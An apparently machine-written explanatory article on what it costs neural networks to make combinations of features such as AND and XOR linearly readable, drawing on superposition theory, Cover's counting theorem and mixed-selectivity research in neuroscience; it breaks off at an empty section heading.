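# What it costs a neural network to make combinations of features linearly readable

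## What it means for a combination of features to be linearly readable

A neural network processes an input, such as a sentence or an image, in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer takes as input. Researchers who study these networks look in the activations for features, which are properties of the input such as "has positive sentiment" or "is about football". Here, a feature is usually either present (1) or absent (0). The standard tool for finding features is the linear readout, or probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, sums the results and adds a constant. The total should match the feature's value. Every later layer starts with the same kind of weighted sum, so the rest of the network can directly use any feature that a linear readout can recover.

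An interaction feature depends jointly on two or more other features and is not a weighted sum of them. For example, "positive and about football" is the AND of two features, and "positive or about football, but not both" is their exclusive-or, written XOR or a ⊕ b. A network can make the separate features readable and still leave their interaction unreadable. For the interaction to be readable, an earlier layer has to compute it, and representing the result uses some of the network's capacity. Researchers disagree about how much of this networks do. Some expect networks to compute combinations by default, whether or not any later step needs them. Others think combinations become readable as a side effect of computation that serves another purpose, and still others think capacity is too scarce for any but the useful combinations. Part of the disagreement arises because "readable" and "cost"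 each have several meanings.

### Two features in a plane

Suppose a network stores two binary features, a and b, along perpendicular directions. The four possible inputs are then the corners of a square, (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). A linear readout with a threshold is a straight line across the square, with "present" on one side and "absent" on the other. The line a + b = 1.5 computes AND by separating (1,1) from the other corners, and the line a + b = 0.5 computes OR by separating (0,0) from the others.

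XOR is present at (1,0) and (0,1) and absent at (0,0) and (1,1), and no line separates the two pairs. Any linear readout has the form r(a,b) = ua + vb + c, so r(1,0) + r(0,1) and r(0,0) + r(1,1) both equal u + v + 2c. If both present cases were above a threshold and both absent cases below it, the first sum would be larger. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) gives the general rule that separation fails exactly when the convex hull of the present cases (the smallest convex region containing them) meets the convex hull of the absent ones. For XOR, the hulls are the two diagonals of the unit square, which cross at its center.

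A line can get at most three of the four XOR cases right. The line for OR, for instance, is wrong only at (1,1). So if the four cases are equally common, a linear probe for XOR can score 75% on activations that contain only a and b, and only a higher score is evidence that XOR is linearly readable. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the idea of linear separability back to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's work of the 1960s, and *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) still uses XOR as the textbook example of a function that needs a hidden layer.

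Now give the network a third coordinate, the product ab, which is 1 only when both features are. The four corners move to (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (1,1,1). They no longer lie in one plane. A readout with three weights and a constant has four adjustable numbers, and those are enough to hit any four target values. For a function f of the two features,

f(a,b) = f(0,0) + [f(1,0) − f(0,0)]a + [f(0,1) − f(0,0)]b + [f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)]ab.

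This formula expresses all 16 Boolean functions of two variables exactly. For example, XOR is a ⊕ b = a + b − 2ab.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, made this point in 2023 to explain why a language model might represent the XOR of two features with no obvious connection. He used a ⊕ b as the third coordinate instead of ab, which is equivalent because ab = (a + b − (a ⊕ b))/2. Three dimensions make every function of the two features linearly readable, which is so useful to later layers that one might expect a network to use the third dimension by default. But Shah added that functions of two such features may seldom be useful, or that the third dimension may sometimes take too much capacity, in which case the model uses only two and can't read arbitrary functions of the pair linearly. Whether the third dimension takes too much capacity is, at least at first, a question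 of arithmetic. Shah's remark prompted experiments that looked for XORs in language models.

### How the count grows

Making every function of two binary features linearly readable takes three dimensions, one more than the features themselves need. For n features, every function is a weighted sum of a constant and the products of all non-empty subsets of the features. There are 2^n − 1 such products, and no other choice of coordinates needs fewer dimensions, because the functions on 2^n inputs form a space of 2^n dimensions and the readout's constant supplies only one of them. Three features therefore need 7 dimensions, ten need 1,023, and a hundred need about 1.3 × 10^30.

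Making every function of n features readable still takes 2^n − 1 dimensions under a laxer standard, where each function only has to be separable, by however thin a gap. This is because a thresholded linear readout in d dimensions can produce all possible labelings of at most d + 1 points. Fewer dimensions can suffice only if fewer functions have to be readable.

A natural limit is to include only products of at most k features, where k is called the order. Reading all of these products exactly takes a number of dimensions equal to the sum of C(n,j) for j from 1 to k, where C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j features out of n. For 100 features, single features and pairs take 100 + 4,950 = 5,050 dimensions, and triples add another 161,700. A linear readout of all products up to order k can recover any function that depends on at most k of the features. For example, the three-way XOR of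 a, b and c is a + b + c − 2(ab + ac + bc) + 4abc.

The figure of 5,050 dimensions applies when the readout must be exact and every pattern of present and absent features can occur. But a given sentence is about very few of the things it could be about, and a later layer can still work despite a small error in the readout. Without these two requirements, the number of dimensions needed can be much smaller.

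### Directions, superposition and the layer that computes

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes features as directions in activation space. Each feature i has a vector aᵢ, and the activation vector is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its feature's value zᵢ. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. A network in superposition uses these almost perpendicular directions to represent m features in d dimensions, where m is larger than d, so the features' directions overlap.

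Reading feature i along a vector bᵢ returns zᵢ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ plus interference, which is the sum of zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ over all other features j. The angle brackets denote the inner product, a measure of overlap. If at most s features are active at once and every overlap is below ε/s, interference stays below ε. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that, for a fixed ε, random directions achieve this once d is on the order of s² log m. It also proves that no linear scheme can do much better, since any such scheme needs at least on the order of (s²/log s) · log(m/s) dimensions, even if it reads each feature along a different direction from the one that represents it. A nonlinear decoder can work with about s log(m/s) dimensions.

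Because of that gap, Garg and colleagues split the usual hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that the activations are a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that each feature can be recovered as a weighted sum of the activations. Elhage and colleagues had treated accessibility as a benefit of linear representation, which is true when there are few features and many dimensions.

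A feature can be recoverable without being linearly readable, and a code that stores single features well can lose one of their combinations while preserving another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a code that stores two independent, equally common features in a single dimension as h = a − b. A nonlinear decoder can recover a as ReLU(h) and b as ReLU(−h), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It errs only when both features are active, which is rare if each is rare. But the best linear readout never explains more than half of a feature's variance, however rare the features are. No decoder can recover AND from h, because h is 0 whether both features are active or neither is. XOR can be recovered exactly, as the absolute value of h.

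For a network to make a combination readable, something nonlinear has to happen, and in most current networks much of that happens in MLP layers. An MLP layer (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) applies a linear map and then a nonlinear function, here ReLU, to each resulting number. Each of these outputs is a neuron. One neuron is enough for one AND:

ReLU(a + b − 1) = ab.

The neuron's input, a + b − 1, is 1 when both features are present, 0 when only one is, and −1 when neither is, so ReLU outputs 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. If a and b are still available alongside that output, the readout a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) gives XOR. They usually are in a language model, because each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. When a and b are in superposition, the neuron's input weights are the sum of their two readout vectors, and its input contains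 interference as well as the signal.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) defines Universal AND as the task of making the AND of every pair of m features readable after one MLP layer. Using one neuron per pair takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons, or 4,950 for a hundred features. The paper treats this as the naive solution, since layers that share neurons among pairs can need far fewer when few features are active at once.

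### Separable, or readable to within ε

"Readable" has two definitions. A feature is linearly separable if some linear readout is higher, by any margin, on every input that has the feature than on every input that lacks it. A feature is readable to within ε if some linear readout gives its value, 0 or 1, with an error below ε on every allowed input. Hänni and colleagues call such features ε-linearly represented. Any feature readable to within an ε below 1/2 is also separable, with 1/2 as the threshold. But a separable feature may not be readable to within a small ε, and AND is the simplest example.

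When the activations contain only a and b, every linear readout r satisfies r(0,0) + r(1,1) = r(1,0) + r(0,1) at the corners of the square. For AND, the correct values add up to 1 on the left and 0 on the right. The errors at the four corners must account for this difference of 1, so at least one corner is off by 1/4 or more. The readout (a + b)/2 − 1/4 has a worst error of exactly 1/4, since it gives −1/4, 1/4 and 3/4 for zero, one and two features. For XOR the difference is 2, so the worst error is at least 1/2, and a readout that always returns 1/2 reaches that minimum. In general, the smallest possible worst error is a quarter of the size of the coefficient on ab in the formula for f, and that size divides the 16 functions into three groups.

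| Functions of a and b | Number | Size of the coefficient on ab | Cases a line gets right | Smallest worst error without ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constants, a, b and their negations | 6 | 0 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| AND, OR, "a but not b" and the like | 8 | 1 | 4 of 4 | 1/4 |
| XOR and its negation | 2 | 2 | 3 of 4 | 1/2 |

A linear probe can classify AND with 100% accuracy by thresholding a + b, even when no layer has computed any interaction. Under the stricter definition, with ε below 1/4, AND requires a dimension like any other interaction. The difference matters when a later weighted sum uses AND to build something new, such as XOR, which equals a + b − 2ab. Replacing ab with its linear approximation, (a + b)/2 − 1/4, gives 1/2 for every input, because the approximation contains no information beyond a and b. A successful probe for AND is therefore no evidence that a network computes ANDs,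 whereas a probe for XOR that exceeds 75% accuracy on balanced cases does show that some interaction has entered the activations.

Thin gaps cause a second problem when a later layer has to work with the features. Hänni and colleagues state a theorem that two features can each be separable while no further MLP layer makes their AND separable. In their example, the activations are points (x, y) anywhere in the square from −1 to 1, with one feature present when x > 0 and the other when y > 0. This example does not support the theorem, because three ReLU neurons can compute x − ReLU(x − y), the smaller of x and y, which is positive exactly when both features are present. If the second feature also counts as present at y = 0, no continuous function separates the AND and the theorem holds as stated, but only because of points that lie exactly on a boundary.

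Their argument does establish the more practically important result that no MLP layer makes this AND readable to within any ε below 1/2. For a small positive t, the points (t, 1) and (−t, 1) are only 2t apart, but AND is 1 at the first and 0 at the second. A readout with error below ε therefore has to rise by more than 1 − 2ε over that distance. A layer with finite weights has a maximum slope, however wide it is, and a small enough t requires a steeper one.

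Features readable to within a small ε do not have this trouble, because the gap leaves room to clean up. Suppose readouts give a and b with errors below ε, where ε is less than 1/4, and let t be the sum of the two readings minus 1. Then t lies within 2ε of 1 when both features are present and below 2ε otherwise. Two neurons turn this into an AND with no error at all:

[ReLU(t − 2ε) − ReLU(t − 1 + 2ε)] / (1 − 4ε).

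Hänni and colleagues prove the general version, that a layer of two neurons makes the AND and OR of such features readable. They note that wider layers can keep the error from growing. A network that computes combinations of combinations over many layers needs this property. Separability may well be enough for a probe that a researcher trains once on a single layer. Many arguments about whether a combination "is there" depend on which of these uses a person has in mind.

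### Five kinds of cost

The word "capacity" is just as ambiguous. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities called capacity in work on superposition, with different assumptions about the inputs, the decoder and the resource being counted. For combinations of features, five resources matter, and a network can be short of one while it has plenty of another.

Shah's remark was about the number of dimensions needed to store a combination. Reading all pairs among 100 features exactly takes 5,050 dimensions. Superposition takes far fewer, because the number of dimensions grows only with the logarithm of the number of stored features, as long as few are active together. But a layer that stores every AND has many more active features to keep apart than the layer before it, since ten active input features make 45 active pairs.

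A network must compute a value before it can store it, and that takes neurons. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit prove that for a broad class of problems, including pairwise logical operations, computing M features in superposition takes at least on the order of √(M log M) neurons. Storing M features, with a fixed limit on how many are active, takes only on the order of log M dimensions. Showing that a high-dimensional space has room for many features therefore does little to show that a network has enough neurons to compute them.

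The same work gives a lower bound on the order of M log M for the number of parameters, the adjustable weights. M outputs can be arranged in M! different orders, so specifying one order takes about M log M bits, which the weights have to store. Shi and colleagues stress that this bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any task in a family, depending on its weights, and not to a single fixed task. Computing all pairs in the standard order, for example, leaves nothing to specify, so the same limits do not apply. The combinations that require many parameters are therefore selected ones, such as 500 particular pairs, while an indiscriminate set can have a short description.

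When a layer stores a combination of features in superposition, the combination's direction overlaps slightly with those of the features already stored there. Whenever the combination is active, this interference makes the readouts of those features less accurate, even if no later layer uses the combination. How much accuracy drops depends on how often the combination is active and on its salience, which is how far the activations move along its direction, so an XOR with low salience might do almost no harm.

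Adding products of features also makes a linear readout harder to learn, both for a later layer in training and for a researcher fitting a probe. If the activations contain only a and b, the readout's values on three of the four possible inputs determine the fourth, since r(1,1) = r(1,0) + r(0,1) − r(0,0). If they also contain ab, the fourth value is independent of the other three, so training data without an input that has both features leaves r(1,1) undetermined. With all the products of n features, each of the 2^n possible inputs that is missing from the training data leaves one more value undetermined. More generally, a linear readout in d dimensions has d + 1 parameters, and the number of examples needed to fit them grows in proportion unless something else constrains the readout.

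When two readouts fit the training examples equally well, training methods often favor the one with smaller weights. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of a toy network for the Universal AND task, compares the weights that two readouts put on the summed outputs of groups of neurons. The readout for a single feature has weights of 4, −4, 8/3 and −8/3. The readout for an XOR has weights of 20/3, 20/3 and −40/3, which form a vector about 2.4 times as long. If both fit the training examples equally well, a probe trained with a penalty on large weights will therefore favor the single feature.

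## The case for computing combinations in advance

Shah argues that the third dimension can help later layers. If those layers often use logical functions of earlier features, a network that makes the functions readable in advance will predict better. Training will then push the weights toward making them readable, because this reduces the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes.

Shah's example is a statement followed by "Yes" or "No". Let a be 1 when the statement is true and b be 1 when the answer is "No". The answer is correct when exactly one of the two is 1, so its correctness is a ⊕ b. A model that predicts text could plausibly use this XOR, because a speaker who has given a wrong answer may well give another.

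The example came out of work on contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that looks for a model's representation of truth without labeled examples. CCS compares two copies of a prompt that differ only in the answer. It subtracts each answer's average activations from the activations of the copies with that answer, so that a probe can't just detect which answer is there. On movie reviews, the probe is meant to find the XOR of the review's sentiment and the answer. But when Shah and his colleagues added an irrelevant word to the prompts, either "banana" or "shed", the method found the XOR of that word and the answer. Subtracting the averages removes the answer's own direction but leaves its XORs with other features. Shah said unpublished plots of the activations also showed a separate direction for the XOR. He guessed that the same pattern would appear in other natural contexts, but called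 this speculation.

The utility view also predicts how strongly a network represents each combination. Training often penalizes large weights, so large activations are worthwhile only for features that greatly reduce the loss. Shah expects most XORs to be less useful than the features they combine, and therefore less salient. He expects XORs of three or more features to be so much less useful that networks never develop them. An XOR that a model uses constantly, such as whether an answer is correct, could be as salient as any basic feature.

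### Computing before the use is known

Shah's version works best for combinations whose use someone can name. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, suggested why a network might compute the others too. He compared a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to the reservoir in reservoir computing, a large network with fixed and usually random connections that turns its input into many nonlinear combinations. The designer trains only a linear readout, which picks out the combinations that suit the task, so the same reservoir can serve tasks that nobody planned for when building it.

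A transformer has no recurrent state (a running summary carried from one step to the next). Branwen argued that its early layers therefore have almost no information about what the prompt will require. A network can compensate by computing many combinations early. Later layers then use attention, which moves information between positions in the text, to select the combinations that suit the prompt, and the remaining layers carry out the task. This account fits well with in-context learning, where a model picks up a new task from examples in its prompt, because the task may never have come up in training.

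The premise about early layers is too strong. Attention gives even the first layer access to every earlier position in the text, so early layers can use some information from the wider prompt. But they lack the results of later processing, such as which task a set of examples illustrates. The argument may need only this weaker premise, since which combinations are useful depends on the task.

Branwen drew several predictions from the comparison. At very low loss there is little left to learn, so XORs without a clear use should fade. They should also fade under training that rewards sparsity and under distillation, where one model learns to reproduce another's outputs, because both discourage computation that doesn't affect the output. Recurrent models, and others that compress their input, should do less speculative computation. Deleting the unused combinations from a trained model should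 make it worse at in-context learning and at transfer learning, where further training adapts the model to a new task.

The deletion test would be the most informative. Someone who thinks capacity is scarce would also expect sparse training to remove unused combinations, so that result wouldn't favor Branwen's account. But if an unused combination is only a by-product of other computation, deleting it should leave in-context learning intact. The test is hard to run cleanly because, in superposition, removing one direction also damages the features that overlap with it. An experimenter would have to compare the damage with that from removing other directions of similar salience. Showing that a combination is unused is also hard. One with no effect on a thousand ordinary prompts may still matter on an unusual prompt, which is where it should help if Branwen is right.

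### How many functions an extra dimension makes available

The mathematics behind this idea is much older than transformers. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out how much a linear readout gains from extra dimensions, and published the result in a journal the following year. He counted labelings, the ways of marking each of N points as present or absent. There are 2^N of them, and a thresholded linear readout with a constant, in d dimensions, can produce

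2 · [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)].

The formula is exact when the points are in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on a line, and in three dimensions that no four lie on a plane. Otherwise it is an upper limit.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a proof that adds one point at a time, which can be illustrated with the square formed by two binary features. A line can label the three corners (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) in all 8 possible ways. The next step adds (1,1). If a line that produces one of these labelings can also pass through (1,1), shifting it slightly puts (1,1) on either side, so the labeling extends in two ways. This is true of six of the eight labelings. The exceptions are the two in which (0,0) has one label and its two neighbors have the other, because no line through (1,1) separates (0,0) from both neighbors. Those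 two extend only to OR and its negation, which leaves out XOR and its negation, so lines produce 6 × 2 + 2 = 14 of the 16 labelings. If the four points don't lie in one plane, all eight labelings extend in both ways, which gives all 16.

Three features have 8 possible inputs and 256 functions. Cover's formula gives these limits:

| Dimensions | Most functions a thresholded readout can produce, of 256 |
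|---|---|
| 3 | 128 |
| 4 | 198 |
| 5 | 240 |
| 6 | 254 |
| 7 | 256 |

The actual number of functions for the three features alone is 104, because the corners of a cube are not in general position. Cover also considered adding products of coordinates as new dimensions. Adding the three pairwise products gives six dimensions and puts the eight points in general position, so a readout can then produce 254 functions, all except the three-way XOR and its negation. The three pairwise products therefore add 150 functions, and including the triple product as a seventh dimension adds the remaining two.

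Computing pairs in advance helps much less with larger groups of features. Cover showed that a linear readout can fit about two random labels per adjustable weight. With exactly twice as many points as weights, it can produce half of all labelings, and in high dimensions the share drops sharply from nearly all to nearly none around that ratio. Ten features have 1,024 possible inputs, so a readout needs at least 512 weights to produce half of all functions. The ten features, their 45 pairs and the constant supply only 56, enough for at most about 2^306 of the 2^1,024 functions. If later layers used arbitrary functions of ten features, pairs would hardly help them. The utility view therefore depends on the useful functions being mostly of low order, or simple in some other way that this count doesn't capture because it treats all functions alike.

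### Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

Neuroscientists have used similar reasoning to explain why many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning and flexible behavior, respond to mixtures of task variables in patterns that look disordered. For example, a neuron may respond to a certain object, but mainly during one kind of task. This property is called mixed selectivity. The selectivity is nonlinear when a neuron's response to a mixture differs from the sum of its responses to the parts, and a neuron with this property carries information about an interaction feature.

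Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analyzed recordings of neurons in monkeys performing a memory task. On each trial, a monkey saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other. After a delay, it had to either recognize the sequence or reproduce it by looking at the objects in the right order. The 12 sequences and 2 kinds of task made 24 conditions, which a readout could divide into two groups in 2^24, or about 16.8 million, ways. The more of these divisions a linear readout of the neurons can produce, the higher the dimensionality of the neural activity.

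If each neuron's average response were a sum of one term for the first object, one for the second and one for the kind of task, the responses would vary along at most 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 dimensions. By Cover's formula, a readout could then produce at most 781,312 of the divisions, less than 5%. With nonlinear mixing, the 24 conditions can occupy up to 23 dimensions, enough for a readout to produce every division. Rigotti and colleagues found that the neurons had highly diverse nonlinear selectivity and that their responses were high-dimensional. They could also decode each task variable from the population after eliminating individual neurons' selectivity to it, so the information was spread across many cells.

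The finding most relevant to whether the combinations are useful is that dimensionality collapsed on trials where the monkeys made errors. The recordings from those trials still contained the identity of the objects, which suggests that the monkeys had lost the combinations but still remembered the objects. But this is a correlation, and something else, such as a lapse of attention, might have caused both.

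In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, mice had to turn left or right, and the rewarded direction was the XOR of a sample cue and a test cue. Cells in the retrosplenial cortex, a region involved in navigation, carried 86% less information about the XOR on error trials than on correct trials with the same cues. The mice completed both kinds of trial with similar timing, so the errors were probably not just lapses of attention. This is good evidence that animals use such combinations. But the XOR was the answer to the task, so we can infer little from this result about combinations that no task requires yet.

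*Reservoir* models, whose internal connections stay fixed during training, bear more closely on that case. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* reports 30 simulations of a reservoir with 1,000 neurons, in which 99.9% of the neurons responded to an interaction between the animal's choice and the phase of the task. The neurons had not learned these combinations for the task, which supports Branwen's point that a network can supply combinations before anyone knows which will be useful. The result also makes mixed selectivity weaker evidence of usefulness, because a brain region might have mixed selectivity even if nothing had ever selected for it. And finding a statistically detectable interaction in a neuron is a much weaker result than showing that a linear readout can recover the combination with small error.

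In the second stage of Branwen's account, later processing selects from what earlier processing computed. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* describes a similar progression in monkeys that compared numbers. Prefrontal activity first represented the numbers together with details such as their order. It then represented the decision, "same" or "different", in a low-dimensional form that did not depend on the particular numbers and generalized to new pairs. This fits the idea of computing widely and then selecting, but the monkeys knew their task, which a language model does not at the start of an unfamiliar prompt.

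### Combinations with no evident use

Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, thought Shah's claim about XORs was wildly implausible and ran experiments to refute it, but his probes found XORs in every case he checked. His remaining objection to the utility view is that these XORs have no evident use. One combined whether a text contains "true" or "false" with whether it contains "banana" or "shed". Another combined whether a statement starts with "Alice" with whether it contains "not". If training produced only the combinations that later layers use, it should not have produced these. Marks concluded that the utility view needs a broader claim, that the network has learned to combine features in general, including pairs that no training example requires.

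A network might conceivably learn to combine all pairs of features more easily than selected pairs, because a rule for all pairs can be shorter than a list of selected ones. Shah made a narrower argument about the word "not", which reverses the truth of a statement. The XOR of "not" with another feature is therefore often useful to a later layer, so a network might compute it for many features all the time and use only some of the results. Marks found this sensible, but it doesn't explain the XOR of "true" and "banana". Shah expects that some XORs, especially the salient ones, are computed because they are useful, and that others are side effects.

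A commenter in the same discussion proposed that networks mainly combine their most salient features, perhaps the top fifty. Fifty features form only 1,225 pairs, few enough for a network to compute in advance. Marks doubted that the truth of a factual statement would be among a model's fifty most salient features, but he was willing to accept the idea with a somewhat larger number.

A network that combines features as a general habit also has to stop at some point. Once a ⊕ b is readable, a later layer that combined all readable pairs would treat it as another feature and combine it too. Two such layers produce combinations of up to four features, and three produce combinations of up to eight. A hundred features have 4,950 pairs but 3,921,225 groups of four. Marks pointed out that a procedure that computes XORs of basic features, but not XORs of XORs, seems to need some record of which directions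 are basic.

Shah's rule about "not" stops by itself, because taking the XOR with the same feature twice gives back the original, but a rule for all pairs has no such stopping point. Marks considered whether only the early layers combine features indiscriminately, while later layers compute a combination only when there is a reason to. This would limit the combinations to pairs only if the early layers did a single round of combining. The idea also doesn't easily explain XORs that involve the truth of a statement, because a model may need several layers to work out whether the statement is true.

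Shah doubts that a network needs any explicit record. If it gives less weight to less useful features, XORs will have small activations, and XORs of XORs will have even smaller ones. But some combinations need large activations. For example, the correctness of a "Yes" or "No" answer is an XOR, and a network that relies on it should represent it as strongly as a basic feature. The network would then start combining it with everything else, as it does with basic features. Declining usefulness could also explain why a network would stop at pairs, if later layers mostly use functions of two or three features at a time. With three features, pairs already make 254 of the 256 functions separable, so the triple product would add only the other two.

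## The case that combinations become readable as a side effect

If some XORs are side effects, as Shah suspects, it is less puzzling that Marks could read combinations with no evident use. A nonlinear layer mixes its input features whatever it is computing, which may leave their combinations readable. On this view, the XOR of "true" and "banana" takes no extra resources to compute, and no later layer has to use it.

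A commenter in the 2024 discussion of Marks's experiments suggested that a network computes feature a slightly differently when feature b is present. Suppose the activations move by a vector A when only a is present, by B when only b is present, and by A + B + δ when both are. If δ doesn't lie in the plane of A and B, some linear readout returns 0 on A, 0 on B and 1 on δ. This readout equals ab, and XOR follows from it. Such a readout exists however short δ is, as long as the difference is systematic, but a short δ requires large weights. If the part of δ outside the plane is a hundredth as long as A, the weights have to be about a hundred times as large as those for reading a, and they magnify noise in the activations by the same factor.

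The commenter's main example was attention. An attention head divides its attention among earlier positions in the text, in shares that add up to 1, and copies information from each position in proportion to its share. Take a head that splits its attention equally among a default position, a word that carries a and a word that carries b, whichever of them are there. The share w of a's word is 1/2 when a is present alone and 1/3 when b is present too. If another head delivers a at full strength, then

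ab = 3a − 6w.

XOR is separable here only because of the second copy of a. With this head alone, the shares add up to 1, so the four cases lie in one plane, and the two diagonals cross as they do in the unit square. Separability also depended on redundancy in a small experiment on random networks by Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher. The commenter expected training to tolerate this kind of interference, because a messy but good enough computation lets a network fit more into the same number of layers.

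Marks favored a different side effect. A language model may have many features that are slightly more common when a and b occur together than either one alone would suggest, and a probe can add up these weak signals to estimate ab. The readout for XOR subtracts twice this estimate, which doubles its noise. If each feature shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation when a and b are both present, and the features' noise is independent, a probe needs about 10,000 of them to get its error rate below 1%. Marks found it surprising that so many features would track a combination of two arbitrary properties, or that a few would track it with very little noise, but he had no explanation he liked better.

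Shah expects that the more basic features an XOR combines, the more weakly it will appear as a side effect. He called this the decay postulate. If this is true, the enormous number of higher-order XORs are too faint to matter, and here too the network doesn't need to record which features are basic. Shah didn't derive the decay or give a rate for it.

### Sharing neurons among pairs

The commenter expected MLP layers to have similar side effects but had no exact explanation of how. Hänni and colleagues give one with their construction for Universal AND, the task of making the AND of every pair of features readable.

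Each neuron in the construction reads each feature with probability p, always with weight 1, and has a bias of −1. Its output is therefore zero unless at least two of the features it reads are active, in which case the output is the number of active features it reads minus 1. The AND of features a and b can be read by averaging the outputs of all the neurons that read both.

Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and p is 0.1. Each neuron reads about 100 features, and about 10,000 × 0.1² = 100 neurons read any given pair. For the pair a and b, those 100 neurons have these average outputs:

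| Active features | Average output | Correct value of a AND b |
|---|---|---|
| a only | 0 | 0 |
| a and b | 1 | 1 |
| a and one other feature | about 0.1 | 0 |
| a, b and one other feature | about 1.1 | 1 |
| Two features other than a and b | about 0.01 | 0 |

The errors of 0.1 arise because about 10 of the 100 neurons also read the other feature, and each of those 10 outputs 1 too much. The same 10,000 neurons make all 499,500 pairs readable, whereas using one neuron per pair would take about 50 times as many.

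The error is larger for some pairs than for others. By a variance formula in *Compressed Computation*, the error from one other feature has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. But there are almost 500 million ways to choose a pair and one other feature, and in the worst of them the error is about 1/3. The definition of "readable to within ε" counts the worst case, and 1/3 is worse than the 1/4 that a readout can achieve from a and b alone. The average is never too low, so subtracting 1/6 from it cuts the worst error to about 1/6. This is better than 1/4, but it is a modest gain for 10,000 neurons. It also applies only when at most two features are active. With a and nine other features active, the average is about 0.9, which the readout can barely distinguish from a true AND.

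The example also has a decay like the one Shah proposed. About 100 neurons read any given pair of features, but only about 10 read any given three and about 1 reads any given four. A readout for a larger combination averages over fewer neurons, so chance affects it more.

### How wide the layer has to be

Each additional active feature adds an error of about p, and the number of neurons per pair is dp². To reduce the error tenfold while keeping 100 neurons per pair, p must be divided by ten and d multiplied by a hundred. In the example, an error of 0.01 would take a million neurons, more than one for each of the 499,500 pairs. In general, the width grows as 1/ε².

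The required width grows much more slowly with the number of features, m. More features mean more pairs that could have a large error by chance, but averaging over slightly more neurons is enough to compensate. Hänni and colleagues prove that a width on the order of (log m)^8/ε² is enough if the layer receives each feature as a separate input and the maximum number of active features stays fixed as m grows. This width is polylogarithmic in m, meaning it grows like a power of log m. The number of pairs grows like m², so for large enough m the shared layer is far smaller than one with a neuron for each pair.

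The required number of neurons can be very large. Shi and colleagues note that for a million features, log₂(m)^8 is about 2.5 × 10^10. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives 2.5 × 10^12 neurons, five times the number of pairs of features. This figure is uncertain because the bound leaves out a constant factor and doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. Using natural logarithms would make it about 19 times smaller.

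But the bound is an upper limit chosen to keep the proof simple, and calculating the probabilities directly gives a much better result. With 600,000 neurons and p at 0.04, the averaging readout, shifted by a constant, almost certainly gives every AND among a million features to within 0.1, on every input with up to three active features. Using one neuron per pair would take 500 billion. With up to ten active features, the same method needs about 30 million neurons. So at finite sizes the method does save neurons when very few features are active, but the number it needs rises quickly as more become active. The theorem doesn't show this rise because it holds s fixed.

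Language models probably don't give each feature a separate input. For features in superposition, Hänni and colleagues first read each feature along its own direction and then apply the same random subsets. They state that a width of about √m is enough for m features, which is 1,000 for a million features, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε.

If the features have random directions, however, interference seems to require a larger width. A neuron sums the readouts of about pm features, and an active feature outside its subset disturbs each readout by about 1/√d, with a random sign. The disturbances add up to about √(pm/d). With p near 1/√d, which is about the smallest value that leaves any neurons for each pair, this sum stays below 1 only if m is less than d^1.5. The width therefore has to be at least about m^(2/3), which is also the figure in the paper's abstract. For a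 million features, this is about 10,000. A specially designed encoding can avoid the interference. For example, if the features' directions match the neurons' random subsets exactly, each neuron receives only the sum it needs.

### Cleaning up between layers

A network that computes combinations of combinations also has to stop errors from building up. Hänni and colleagues put a correction layer after each layer that computes ANDs. Every feature has a random pattern of +1s and −1s on about √(d/s) of the correction layer's neurons. The layer reads all the features, adds up the patterns of those that are present, and rounds the total at each neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. A few ReLUs can do the rounding, which removes any error smaller than 1/3 in the total before it reaches the next layer.

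Rounding fails when the combined readout errors at a neuron exceed 1/3, or when the patterns of three or more active features overlap there and push the total outside the range. Hänni and colleagues conclude that a network of width about m^(2/3)·s² can compute a logical circuit with m features at each step. The number of steps can be as large as a power of m, and each step takes two layers. The guarantee covers all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that activate at most s features at every step.

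At realistic sizes, the correction handles fewer features than the exponent suggests. With 10,000 neurons and four active features in random directions, each readout has a typical error of 0.02. If there are 10,000 features in total, about 50 patterns include any given neuron, and their errors typically add up to 0.14, which rounding usually removes. With 100,000 features, about 500 patterns include it, and the errors typically add up to 0.45, which is too large for rounding to remove reliably. So a layer of 10,000 neurons can correct the readouts of roughly 10,000 features, although d^1.5 is a million.

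Shi and colleagues describe the argument for deep circuits as a proof sketch with draft supporting material. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025), which studies how one large network can run many small ones on shared neurons, corrects mistakes in earlier, similar calculations of how errors spread across layers. In its construction, most of the error comes from active circuits whose signals leak into inactive ones. The single-layer result is better supported, and it is the one that matters most for the incidental view, which requires only that pairs be readable, not that the network compute anything further with them.

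### A random layer is enough

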